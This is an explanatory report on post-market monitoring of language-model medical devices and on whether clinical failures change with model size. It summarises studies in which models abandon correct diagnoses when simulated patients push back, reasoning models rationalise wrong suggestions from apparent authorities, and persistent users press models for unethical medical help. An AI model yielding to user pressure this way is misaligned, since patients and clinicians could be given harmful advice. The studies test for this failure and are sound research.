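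FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A language model could read every output instead of a sample. But if it is built on the same base model as the device, it may make the same mistakes, and a supplier's update could change both at the same time.

In **re-benchmarking**, the maker repeats the pre-market tests after a known change or on a schedule, such as nightly, and compares the scores with the original ones. This still misses failures on kinds of cases the tests don't include, but the maker could add cases from clinician review and incident reports so that the test set isn't limited to what it knew before launch.

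**Control charts.** Factories have long used these to tell a real deterioration from ordinary variation. One common type is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. The maker chooses an acceptable failure rate $p_0$ and a higher rate $p_1$ that it wants to detect. Each case $t$ has $x_t = 1$ if the device failed and $x_t = 0$ otherwise. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the score after each case is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-x_t)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right).$$

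The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. For kidney patients, with $p_0 = 1\%$ and $p_1 = 15\%$, each failure adds 2.71 to the score and each success subtracts 0.15, though the score can't fall below zero. With $h = 5$, any three failures among 23 consecutive kidney patients set off the alarm. A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. A later section examines this delay.

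A chart of the overall failure rate would be useless here, because the update lowers that rate and so makes a chart designed to detect a rise less likely to raise an alarm. The maker needs a separate chart for each important stratum, and with 50 charts some will raise false alarms.

Each chart also needs ongoing data on whether the device was right. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien et al., 2024) proposes repeated validation for devices that diagnose or predict disease, and notes that this is practical only if hospitals can obtain the true diagnosis or outcome with reasonable effort, ideally automatically. An insulin app linked to a glucose monitor might collect outcomes automatically by counting episodes of low blood sugar after its advice, although the advice would not have caused every episode.

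Incident reports depend on a patient, clinician or company noticing that something went wrong, suspecting the device and reporting it. A kidney patient who collapses after too much insulin may never mention the dosing app, and the doctor may blame the kidney disease. Reports can reveal a failure that nobody anticipated, but an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. It is also impossible to calculate a failure rate from the number of reports without knowing how many patients used the device.

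### Paragon's proposal

The fullest plan for combining these methods is *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), published by the Paragon Health Institute, a health-policy think tank. It would concentrate monitoring on devices that give unpredictable outputs and pose a medium or high risk of harm. Coleman consults for healthcare businesses, and Pencina is chief data scientist of Duke Health, a hospital system that could use such a scheme.

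One proposal is periodic revalidation for devices whose design is predictable but whose outputs may shift as they take in new data. This would rerun the maker's original test cases at intervals that lengthen while the results stay stable. Reusing the cases saves money, but lengthening the intervals assumes that past stability predicts future stability. A supplier's update breaks that assumption, so it should trigger a new test immediately.

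Devices whose design makes their outputs unpredictable, which would include most devices built on language models, would have performance monitoring instead. Hospitals would use their electronic records to collect wrong outputs, safety events, signs of deterioration and bad outcomes, including malfunctions that hurt nobody. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary results in a registry, which would send alerts to the maker, the hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA.

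Pooling records across hospitals would be especially useful for detecting capability-dependent failures. A hospital with five kidney patients a month might see one failure and dismiss it, while 100 such hospitals together would see about 75. If results worsened at all of them in the same week, a change in the model would be a more likely explanation than a change in the patients. A registry based on hospital records could still miss much of what happens when patients use an app at home.

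Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but makers have less reason to share data when they have more to hide. Coleman and Pencina call pre-market review necessary but insufficient, and want to add monitoring to it rather than make it lighter.

### How well monitoring has worked

The best numbers come from recalls. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database, counting each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event. They found 182 events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and delay or loss of function for 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have been unrelated to AI.

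Seventy-nine of the recall events, or 43.4%, occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That figure is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. The 43.4% may be somewhat inflated, because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may be missing early failures. A supporter of monitoring could reply that somebody found the faults within a year. The study does not report how the faults were found or how many patients they had harmed, so it can't settle the question. Even after discovery, 108 events (59.3%) were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

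Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. This is an association, and validated devices may differ in other ways. But it is a difficulty for anyone who wants to reduce testing before release, and it does not support the idea that a maker can safely skip validation and rely on later corrections.

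Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch sooner. The companies' products may instead be more widely used, which gives people more chances to notice a fault.

Recalls are an uncertain guide to language-model devices because almost all the AI devices on the market were narrow systems. The study also excluded software updates not labelled as recalls, so such data might never include a case where a maker found that a new base model gave bad advice and quietly restored the old one.

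FDA's database of adverse-event reports is another possible source, and Handley and colleagues searched it in 2024 for safety problems related to AI. Its value depends on whether the people filing reports know and record what the AI did. FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme also kept many adverse events from public view until 2019, according to Coleman and Pencina. MedTech Dive reports that the American Hospital Association, in its comments on the 2025 request, asked FDA to add AI-specific risks to adverse-event reporting.

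There seems to be no well-documented case of monitoring catching a fault that a new base model introduced into a medical device. The closest example in Hellmeier and colleagues is a commercial program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts per patient rose substantially across a sample of 24 hospitals, and at least one large academic hospital switched the program off. Monitoring worked in the sense that people noticed and acted. But the problem came from a change in the patients rather than in the model, and a jump in alerts is much easier to notice than a few wrong doses among kidney patients.

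### Who can act on a warning

The hospital can usually act fastest, by no longer using the device. But as Hellmeier and colleagues point out, it can't repair the device, because it lacks the technical access and a change may need regulatory approval. The maker can rewrite instructions, add a safeguard or send kidney patients to another model. If the fault lies in a base model rented from a supplier, only the supplier can correct the model or keep the old version running. A patient using an app at home may have no hospital monitoring the results.

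MedTech Dive reports that FDA's discussion paper makes the device maker responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, institutions and payers. Hospitals agree that monitoring is mainly the maker's job. The American Hospital Association told FDA in 2025 that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may lack the staff to monitor AI. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, also holds vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but told MedTech Dive that in her experience "that's not always happening". The technology trade group CTA says there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools or how.

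Device makers have resisted a general duty to monitor. In the 2025 comments, the trade group AdvaMed called for a risk-based approach under existing quality rules. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which do not keep learning in use, may need no monitoring. But if a device maker rents its model, the supplier can replace it even if it never learns from the device's patients. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the device maker's own model.

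A contract can close part of this gap. A device maker could insist on notice of updates, a period in which both versions remain available so that it can first run the new model in shadow deployment, and the right to return to the old version. Without these terms, the maker may learn of a change only through its effects on patients.

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale. But Coleman and Pencina report that FDA has described this authority as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said the agency can't by itself oversee AI after release. Quality rules leave another gap. They require new verification when a design changes, but Lenz observes that a generative device's performance can drift without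 any discrete modification. She thinks those rules may need updating.

AdvaMed has argued that FDA's existing powers are enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The timing of these powers matters as much as their extent. Before release, FDA can refuse to clear a device until the maker provides evidence. Afterwards, the maker is already selling the device, and the agency has to find the problem, prove it and compel a response. A time-limited clearance, as Lee and colleagues propose, would restore some of that leverage, since a maker that failed to deliver the promised data would lose the right to sell the device.

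## Do clinical failures depend on model size?

How much evidence a regulator should demand before release depends partly on how often clinical failures get worse as models grow. If they seldom do, a maker who moves to a larger model can mostly rely on repeating the old tests, but otherwise the maker has to look for new failures at every change. Researchers have compared models of different sizes on written radiology questions, in simulated consultations and in conversations where a patient insists on the wrong diagnosis. These were general-purpose models or medically tuned versions of them, not finished devices treating patients.

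### 34 models on 200 radiology questions

The broadest comparison is *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It uses a framework called SaFE-Scale to test 34 open-weight models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The models come from seven families and have 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The questions describe scans in words, so no model had to read an image.

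Before the researchers ran any model, a radiologist marked which options would be high-risk errors, including those that could cause delay or major mismanagement. In one published example, a newborn's chest X-ray points to scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains to the wrong place. Two of the wrong options count as high-risk errors because they would change the baby's treatment, for instance by prompting an urgent assessment for surgery. The third names an overlapping condition and would not change the treatment. The researchers also counted "dangerous overconfidence", meaning a harmful wrong answer that a model repeats when asked the same question many times, usually 20.

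Every model answered every question under six conditions. The table gives averages over the 34 models, in percent.

| Condition | What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | A short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
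| Standard retrieval | Passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Agentic retrieval | A report that an AI pipeline compiled from Radiopaedia | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Maximum context | As many retrieved passages as the model could hold | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

This gave 204 values of each measure, one for every model in every condition. Wind and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in those values was associated with the condition and how much with the model family. For high-risk errors, condition accounted for 45%, family for 8%, and particular pairings of family and condition for 4%. They conclude that safety depends mainly on how a hospital deploys a model, and less on the model's scale or family.

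The figures do not show whether model size matters, because they group models by family, and models in the same family can differ greatly in size. The Mistral models in the study range from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters. Any effect of size within a family is part of the remaining 43% of the variance, along with the effects of generation, architecture and tuning. Size could therefore matter very little or nearly as much as condition. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate its effect.

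The 45% also depends on two conditions, clean and conflict evidence, that no hospital could provide, since nobody can write an explanation of the right answer before knowing it. Dropping them would remove about 96% of the variation between condition averages (measured as a sum of squares). High-risk errors range only from 9.6% to 12.0% across the other four conditions, and condition would probably explain less than 5% of the variance among them. The result is still useful as an upper limit. Good evidence cut the typical spread in high-risk error rates between models of the same family from 3.8 percentage points to 1.0.

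The supplementary results allow a few comparisons by size, again in percent.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | High-risk, closed-book | High-risk, standard retrieval | Overconfidence, closed-book | Overconfidence, standard retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
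| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

In the Qwen3 family, high-risk errors fall gradually as the models grow. The larger Mistral model does slightly worse than the smaller one without documents and slightly better with them, but each difference is two questions out of 200. The larger model uses only 41 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two models differ less in effective size than in total parameters. Neither family shows a size threshold for clinical failures.

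Dangerous overconfidence changes less consistently with model size. As the Qwen3 models grow, it falls from 12 questions to 6 without documents but rises from 5 to 9 with retrieved documents. Chance could easily explain changes this small, but they are still a good reason to compare model sizes using the device's own documents, since testing the model without them could show the opposite trend. Across the whole study, more accurate models were no less confident in their wrong answers, so a hospital can't assume that a stronger model will be less confident when it is wrong.

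When a model gave no valid answer, the researchers counted it as wrong but not as a high-risk error, so the smallest models will look safer than they are if they broke the answer format most often. The radiologist's labels are also hard to reproduce. A second radiologist marked 69% of the options as high-risk, against 33% for the first, and the two agreed on only 60%. The second radiologist was less experienced and seems to have used a lower threshold, since they also marked 269 of the 289 options the first had marked. Both models in a comparison are scored against the same labels, but when they differ by only two questions, changing a few labels could reverse their order.

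### The questions that most models got wrong

High-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. When answering without documents, more than half the models made a high-risk error on each of the worst 15 questions. These questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of high-risk errors. All 34 models got the same two questions wrong. On one of these, about brain imaging in a child, 33 models chose a high-risk option.

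If every model from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters gets a question wrong, the failure doesn't depend on capability, and the question itself could be bad. About 65% of the models still made a high-risk error on the brain-imaging question after reading an explanation of the correct answer. The important questions for a size comparison are those that small models get right and large ones get wrong. The published ranking can't identify them because it combines all the models, so a question that only the ten largest failed would look the same as one that only the ten smallest failed.

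The breakdown by subspecialty shows a local loss that the overall score hides. Agentic retrieval raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but on the 43 chest questions accuracy fell from 72.3% to 69.1% and high-risk errors rose from 16.1% to 18.3%. On one neuroradiology question, the share of models making a high-risk error rose from 29% to 91%. Every model received the same AI-written report for a given question, so a misleading report could affect nearly all of them at once. The cause was a change in the documents, which comparing only model sizes would not have revealed.

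### Referrals in a simulated general practice

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refer the right patients to specialists. It uses 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners, checked by two senior physicians. A language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, forgetful or confused. The model under test has at most ten turns to ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer. The test set has 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 whom a general practitioner could manage.

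The table shows the results for three model families as percentages. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-o1 are medical models based on Qwen2.5, so they are not fully independent evidence.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 40.4 | 89.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 49.1 | 68.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 54.1 | 54.7 | 52.8 |
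| Lingshu | 7 | 47.1 | 90.0 | 31.0 |
| Lingshu | 32 | 50.9 | 62.2 | 35.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 7 | 48.9 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 72 | 62.3 | 39.3 | 60.2 |

In Chen and colleagues' results table, missed referrals fell as the Qwen2.5 models got larger, from 180 of the 201 patients to 137 and then 110. Yet they write that the two larger models "miss almost twice as many patients" as the smallest, which would be a clinical case of inverse scaling. That sentence looks like a mistake, since it contradicts the table and they also describe the 7-billion-parameter model elsewhere as almost never referring high-risk patients.

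Unnecessary referrals rose from 60 of the 284 manageable patients with the smallest model to 156 and then 150 with the larger ones. Moving from the smallest model to the largest would avoid 70 missed referrals and add 90 unnecessary ones. That is probably worthwhile if the missed patients have cancer, but it still means delay, worry and cost for the others. The smallest model avoided unnecessary referrals largely by managing nearly everyone itself, so the rise is hardly evidence that the larger models lost a skill.

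Taken literally, these figures mean that every Qwen2.5 model referred a larger share of the patients who did not need a referral than of those who did (55% against 32% for the middle model, with 32 billion parameters). Either the models were worse than chance at telling the two groups apart, or some consultations that never reached a decision were counted as unnecessary referrals. The second explanation is plausible for the 32-billion-parameter model, which used nearly nine of its ten turns on average. It also repeated questions 1.8 times per consultation, compared with 0.3 times for the largest model and never for the smallest. This repetition is a small clinical example of a failure that rises with model size and then falls.

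In this study, diagnostic accuracy rose and missed referrals fell steadily with model size. Unnecessary referrals jumped between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in one family, barely rose in another and fell in the third. Better diagnosis did not guarantee better referral among models from different companies either. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model of unknown size, had the best diagnostic accuracy at 70.0% but missed 67.2% of referrals, more than the largest Qwen2.5 model.

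### Standing up to the user

A model can also give the right answer and then abandon it because the user objects, which researchers call sycophancy. Most of the medical evidence suggests that larger models do this less, although earlier work on general-purpose models found that sycophancy grew with size.

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on medical questions accompanied by a wrong suggestion. Larger models were clearly better at resisting the suggestion. The score accounts for answers that would have changed by chance anyway, because an unstable small model could otherwise look more compliant than it is.

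*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit of model size that was harder to interpret. The researchers gave nine models 1,391 cases and asked for a list of likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then argued for a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without adding any symptoms. When that diagnosis was close to the correct one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its leading diagnosis 80.2% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But on the set of cases where the researchers measured accuracy, both models became about 22 percentage points less accurate. The smaller model was probably wrong more often to begin with, so many of its changes did not lower its accuracy.

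The 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models also lost almost the same accuracy, 11.3 and 11.4 points. Other differences between models mattered more than size. The smaller Qwen model changed its diagnosis far less often than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. MedGemma, a medically tuned version of Google's Gemma, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of these conversations, compared with 79.2% for the untuned model of the same size. The two Llama models come from slightly different releases, so even the 15-point difference between them may not be entirely due to size.

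*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models would keep refusing unethical medical requests, in Japanese, as a user became more persistent. Larger models scored higher for safety in all five model series compared by size. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen3 scored 5.60 with 8 billion parameters and 6.40 with 32 billion. Most series had only two sizes, too few to show a threshold.

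The benefit of size also weakened when conditions changed. II-Medical, a medically tuned version of Qwen3, scored 4.50 at the smaller size and 4.85 at the larger, so tuning lowered the larger model's score more and removed over half of the gain from size. In English, MedGemma handled about 16% of conversations safely at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and II-Medical handled about 8% safely at both of its sizes. A maker who tunes a larger model for medicine therefore can't assume it will keep the original's safety advantage. This evidence concerns deliberate misuse and has little bearing on whether a model gives a kidney patient the right dose.

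The particular question may matter more than the model. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five models and 500 medical questions to see whether models gave in when users challenged their answers. The odds of giving in were about 16 times as high for the type of question that most often led models to give in as for an average question. They were 5.6 times as high for a susceptible model as for an average one. The study did not vary model size systematically, and the rate of giving in did not follow size across its five models. A 24-billion-parameter model gave in less often than two models with about 70 billion, while one with 120 billion almost never did. As in the radiology study, a tester who chose different questions could get a very different failure rate.

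### More calculation for each answer

Raising a medical model's reasoning budget usually seems to help, at least on examination questions. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the budget in several model families, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 256 to 512 tokens, for example, helped about as much as going from 512 to 1,024. This gradual trend, with no threshold, fits the medical benchmark results of Warner and colleagues, described earlier.

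How the tester lengthens the reasoning could affect the result. *m1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, uses two methods. One sets a maximum number of tokens, and the model may stop sooner. The other forces the model to continue by deleting the marker that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait". A device maker who raises the token limit is using the first method. If accuracy falls only when a tester forces the model to continue after it would have stopped, the drop may never occur in the device.

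Tests on general-purpose models show that accuracy can fall when the reasoning gets too long. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), a model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then declined steadily as the researchers made it reason for longer. Zhou and colleagues also associated longer reasoning with models abandoning correct answers. But *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* notes that how much reasoning a model needs may differ substantially between medicine and fields such as mathematics, so device makers have to test each device to find its limit.

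Christophe and colleagues found that "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, scored well on ordinary medical questions. But when someone with apparent authority suggested a wrong answer, the models often used their reasoning to justify it. A maker who tested only with neutral questions would see the higher accuracy and miss this weakness.

Another way to use more computing power is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and take its most common answer. Wind and colleagues tried this with eight models, drawing 20 answers per question from most of them. Without documents, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%, less than one question per model. With retrieved documents, high-risk errors fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. Voting corrects random mistakes, but these models mostly repeated the same mistake when asked again.

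Combining models of different sizes did little better. When Wind and colleagues took a majority vote of the 4-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the result was no more accurate than the largest model alone. All three models chose the same wrong option on 15 of the 200 questions. These shared errors show the size of a weakness in the old-against-new comparisons described earlier, because clinicians who reviewed only the cases where the 4- and 32-billion-parameter models disagreed would not see them.

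### Models that read images

None of the clinical size comparisons above tested models on images, although most authorised AI devices read images. Wind and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to such devices. A model that reads scans can misperceive the image, reason badly about what it perceived, or lose information between the two steps, and a confident written answer may not show which error occurred.

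Size is also harder to define for these models. Many combine an image component with a language model, and a supplier may enlarge one without the other. A larger language model could write a more convincing report even though the unchanged image component had missed a tumour. In the general-purpose vision-language sweep described earlier, no smaller model's lead on pathology questions remained significant after statistical correction. To find out whether size matters for reading pathology slides, a hospital would need to test several sizes of the image component on the same slides and separate the results by tumour type and slide scanner.

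### Sharp thresholds or uneven change

These studies report no serious clinical error that is nearly absent in small models and common in large ones. Average performance typically improves gradually with model size, though some behaviours stay flat or get worse over part of the size range. The closest result to a threshold is the rise in Qwen2.5's unnecessary referrals, but these were already common in the smallest model.

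This is only weak evidence that thresholds are rare in medicine. Most of the comparisons have two or three model sizes, so a failure could appear between them or just above the largest. The strata are also small (SaFE-Scale has 11 nuclear medicine questions and 13 on breast imaging), so an error confined to one drug or one rare disease would probably not come up.

Averages can also turn sharp changes into a smooth curve. Suppose each of 100 questions has its own model size at which models suddenly start to get it wrong. If those sizes are spread evenly over the range, the overall failure rate will rise in a straight line, even though the change on each question is abrupt. The relevant curve for a patient is therefore the one for cases like their own. The choice of measure can also make a gradual change look sudden, a dispute that the next section covers.

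Researchers could look for such steps in the model outputs that Wind and colleagues have published, which include six sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They could list the questions that the smaller models answered correctly and the larger ones got dangerously wrong, then ask radiologists whether those questions have anything in common. With 200 questions, this could suggest strata to test but not establish how common the failures are.

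A convincing answer would require models trained for the purpose. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. Train eight sizes from 1 billion to 400 billion parameters, each about 2.4 times as large as the last, on the same data with the same design and tuning. Train some of the smaller sizes several times from different random starting points, to see how much the failure rates vary by luck.
2. Train a few small models on more text, so that they use as much training compute as larger ones. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model needs ten times as much text as a 70-billion-parameter model to match it. If a failure appears in both, training compute is a likelier cause than size.
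3. Build the same device around every model, with the same documents and safeguards. Run it once with common instructions and once with instructions tuned for each size, and repeat the tests at several reasoning budgets.
4. Test enough cases in each dangerous stratum, with labels from several clinicians, and ask every question more than once.
5. Define a threshold in advance, such as a high-risk error rate below 1% at one size and above 5% at the next. Confirm any jump on new cases, then train models between the two sizes to see how steep it is.

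Few device makers could afford this, and even a large developer might stop at 70 billion parameters. A developer that already trains models in a range of sizes to plan its largest ones could do the work for far less money by saving the smaller models and running the clinical tests on them. If a jump appeared in one stratum and recurred in a second model family, regulators would have a specific reason to require new tests of that stratum whenever a device moved to a larger model.

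## Can a larger model's failures be predicted from smaller ones?

A device maker who could forecast a larger model's failures would know what to test before adopting it. If the maker forecast from the smaller models in a family that the error rate for kidney patients would exceed 5% at 70 billion parameters, it could collect kidney cases in advance, write a safeguard or keep the old model. In the United States, a forecast would also help the maker judge whether the change needs a new FDA clearance.

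Most research on predicting larger models' behavior from smaller ones covers what general-purpose models will be able to do, with little on how they will fail. It is still relevant because some errors become possible only when a model gains a particular ability. For example, an insulin app can't misread a handwritten dose until its model can read handwriting.

### Predictable loss and sudden abilities

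Developers can predict a larger model's training loss fairly accurately. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in a text, and it falls as the model gives the right token a higher probability. In a series of models with similar designs and enough training text, loss follows a scaling law:

$$L(N) = L_0 + cN^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and $L_0$ is the loss that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate $L_0$, $c$ and $\alpha$ from smaller models. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, each tenfold increase in size removes about a fifth of the loss above $L_0$.

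A developer can't tell from a model's loss which tasks it will be able to do. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes this as a serious difficulty for regulators, who may understand a new ability only when it is too late to intervene effectively.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion, so the task alone did not determine the threshold. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that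 the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design, an improvement that extrapolating from GPT-3's scores would not have predicted.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each of a task's $n$ steps right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets them all right with probability $p^n$. The results for a ten-step task are as follows.

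| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the whole task from 11% to 60%. A tester who recorded only whole-task success could mistake steady progress for a new ability. Steps are rarely independent in practice, but multiplying the accuracies of the steps roughly reproduces the published curves.

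When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jump in performance with model size became a gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, the small models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other requires picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

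The way a test is scored does not explain every jump in performance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps on two standard benchmarks even when performance is measured by the probability of the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that some abilities appear only once training loss falls below a certain level, whether or not the measure is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same time in small models. The 2023 reply is probably right about most of the early examples, but a device maker can't assume that a finer measure will always reveal a smooth trend.

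### Why an artefact of scoring can still harm a patient

Harm in medicine is often all-or-nothing too. If an app gets nine steps of an insulin calculation right and then misplaces the decimal point, the patient still takes the wrong dose. So a jump in the rate of wrong doses would matter even if it came entirely from the arithmetic of $p^n$.

The same arithmetic can make a more capable model more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent that writes prescriptions picks the wrong drug for 2% of patients, whichever model it uses. It then has to complete ten more steps, such as opening the record and filling in the form, before a pharmacy receives the order. With a smaller model that gets 80% of steps right, the wrong order goes through for about 2 patients in 1,000. With a larger model that gets 95% right, it goes through for about 12 in 1,000, because the larger model completes all ten steps more often.

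In this example, a finer measure gives early warning. A tester who ran the smaller model on 200 simulated patients and counted completed wrong orders would more likely than not see none. But a tester who logged individual steps would find 80% accuracy, and the maker could then calculate how often a model with 95% accuracy would complete wrong orders.

Predicting a larger model's failures from smaller ones requires tracking the probability of the dangerous answer as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer with the wrong options, as multiple-choice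 scoring must, that share fell to about 40%, because the probability of each wrong option rises or falls in its own way as models grow.

Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 30% to the right insulin dose and 20% to a tenfold overdose, while a larger model assigns 40% to the right dose and 45% to the overdose. The right dose has become more likely, but the overdose is now the most likely answer. A manufacturer that tracked only the probability of the right dose would expect the larger model to do better.

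### Asking the same question 100,000 times

One way to forecast an ability is to measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had small models answer each question repeatedly until an answer passed, up to about 100,000 times. If a model needs $K$ tries to produce $r$ passes, its estimated success rate is $r/K$. This method can distinguish a rate of 1 in 50,000 from zero.

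To extend the trend, they reasoned that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each token follows a scaling law and falls towards zero, the success rate at size $N$ is

$$P(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}),$$

so $\ln(-\ln P)$ plotted against $\ln N$ is a straight line. The extreme-value forecasts described earlier use a similar transformation, but they predict how one model will behave on more questions.

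Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On a programming test, they forecast a success rate of 5.99%, which matched the actual rate. Such close agreement was partly luck. A simpler version of the method forecast 6.55%, and the better version's forecast was about a fifth too high on a task of guessing films from emojis. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the forecast. On five of eight further tasks, performance improved faster than the formula allows, and the other three lacked usable estimates for the smallest models.

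A device maker could count dangerous answers instead of correct ones. Suppose the probability $P$ of a dangerous answer to a question is 1 in 100,000 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1 in 1,000 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Then $-\ln P$ falls from 11.5 to 6.9, which is 0.6 times its earlier value. If another eightfold increase in size multiplied it by 0.6 again, it would fall to 4.1, a failure rate of 1.6%. But if the maker assumed that $P$ rises a hundredfold with each eightfold increase, the forecast would be 10%. The two measurements fit both assumptions equally well.

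The formula is also harder to justify for failures, because it assumes that a good enough model will nearly always give the answer in question. That is doubtful when the answer is an overdose, though reasonable for a correct program. The method suits only errors that software can recognise, such as a dose above a fixed limit, because no clinician can grade 100,000 answers to one question. It also doesn't work well for multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides small improvements.

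### Bringing an ability forward

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model acquires an ability at a higher training loss, and so usually at a smaller size, than a model that sees only a few examples in its instructions. More examples bring the ability forward further. They fitted the curve

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

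where $E$ is the loss at which the ability appears and $D$ is the number of training examples. Following the curve back to a handful of examples gives the point at which models should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

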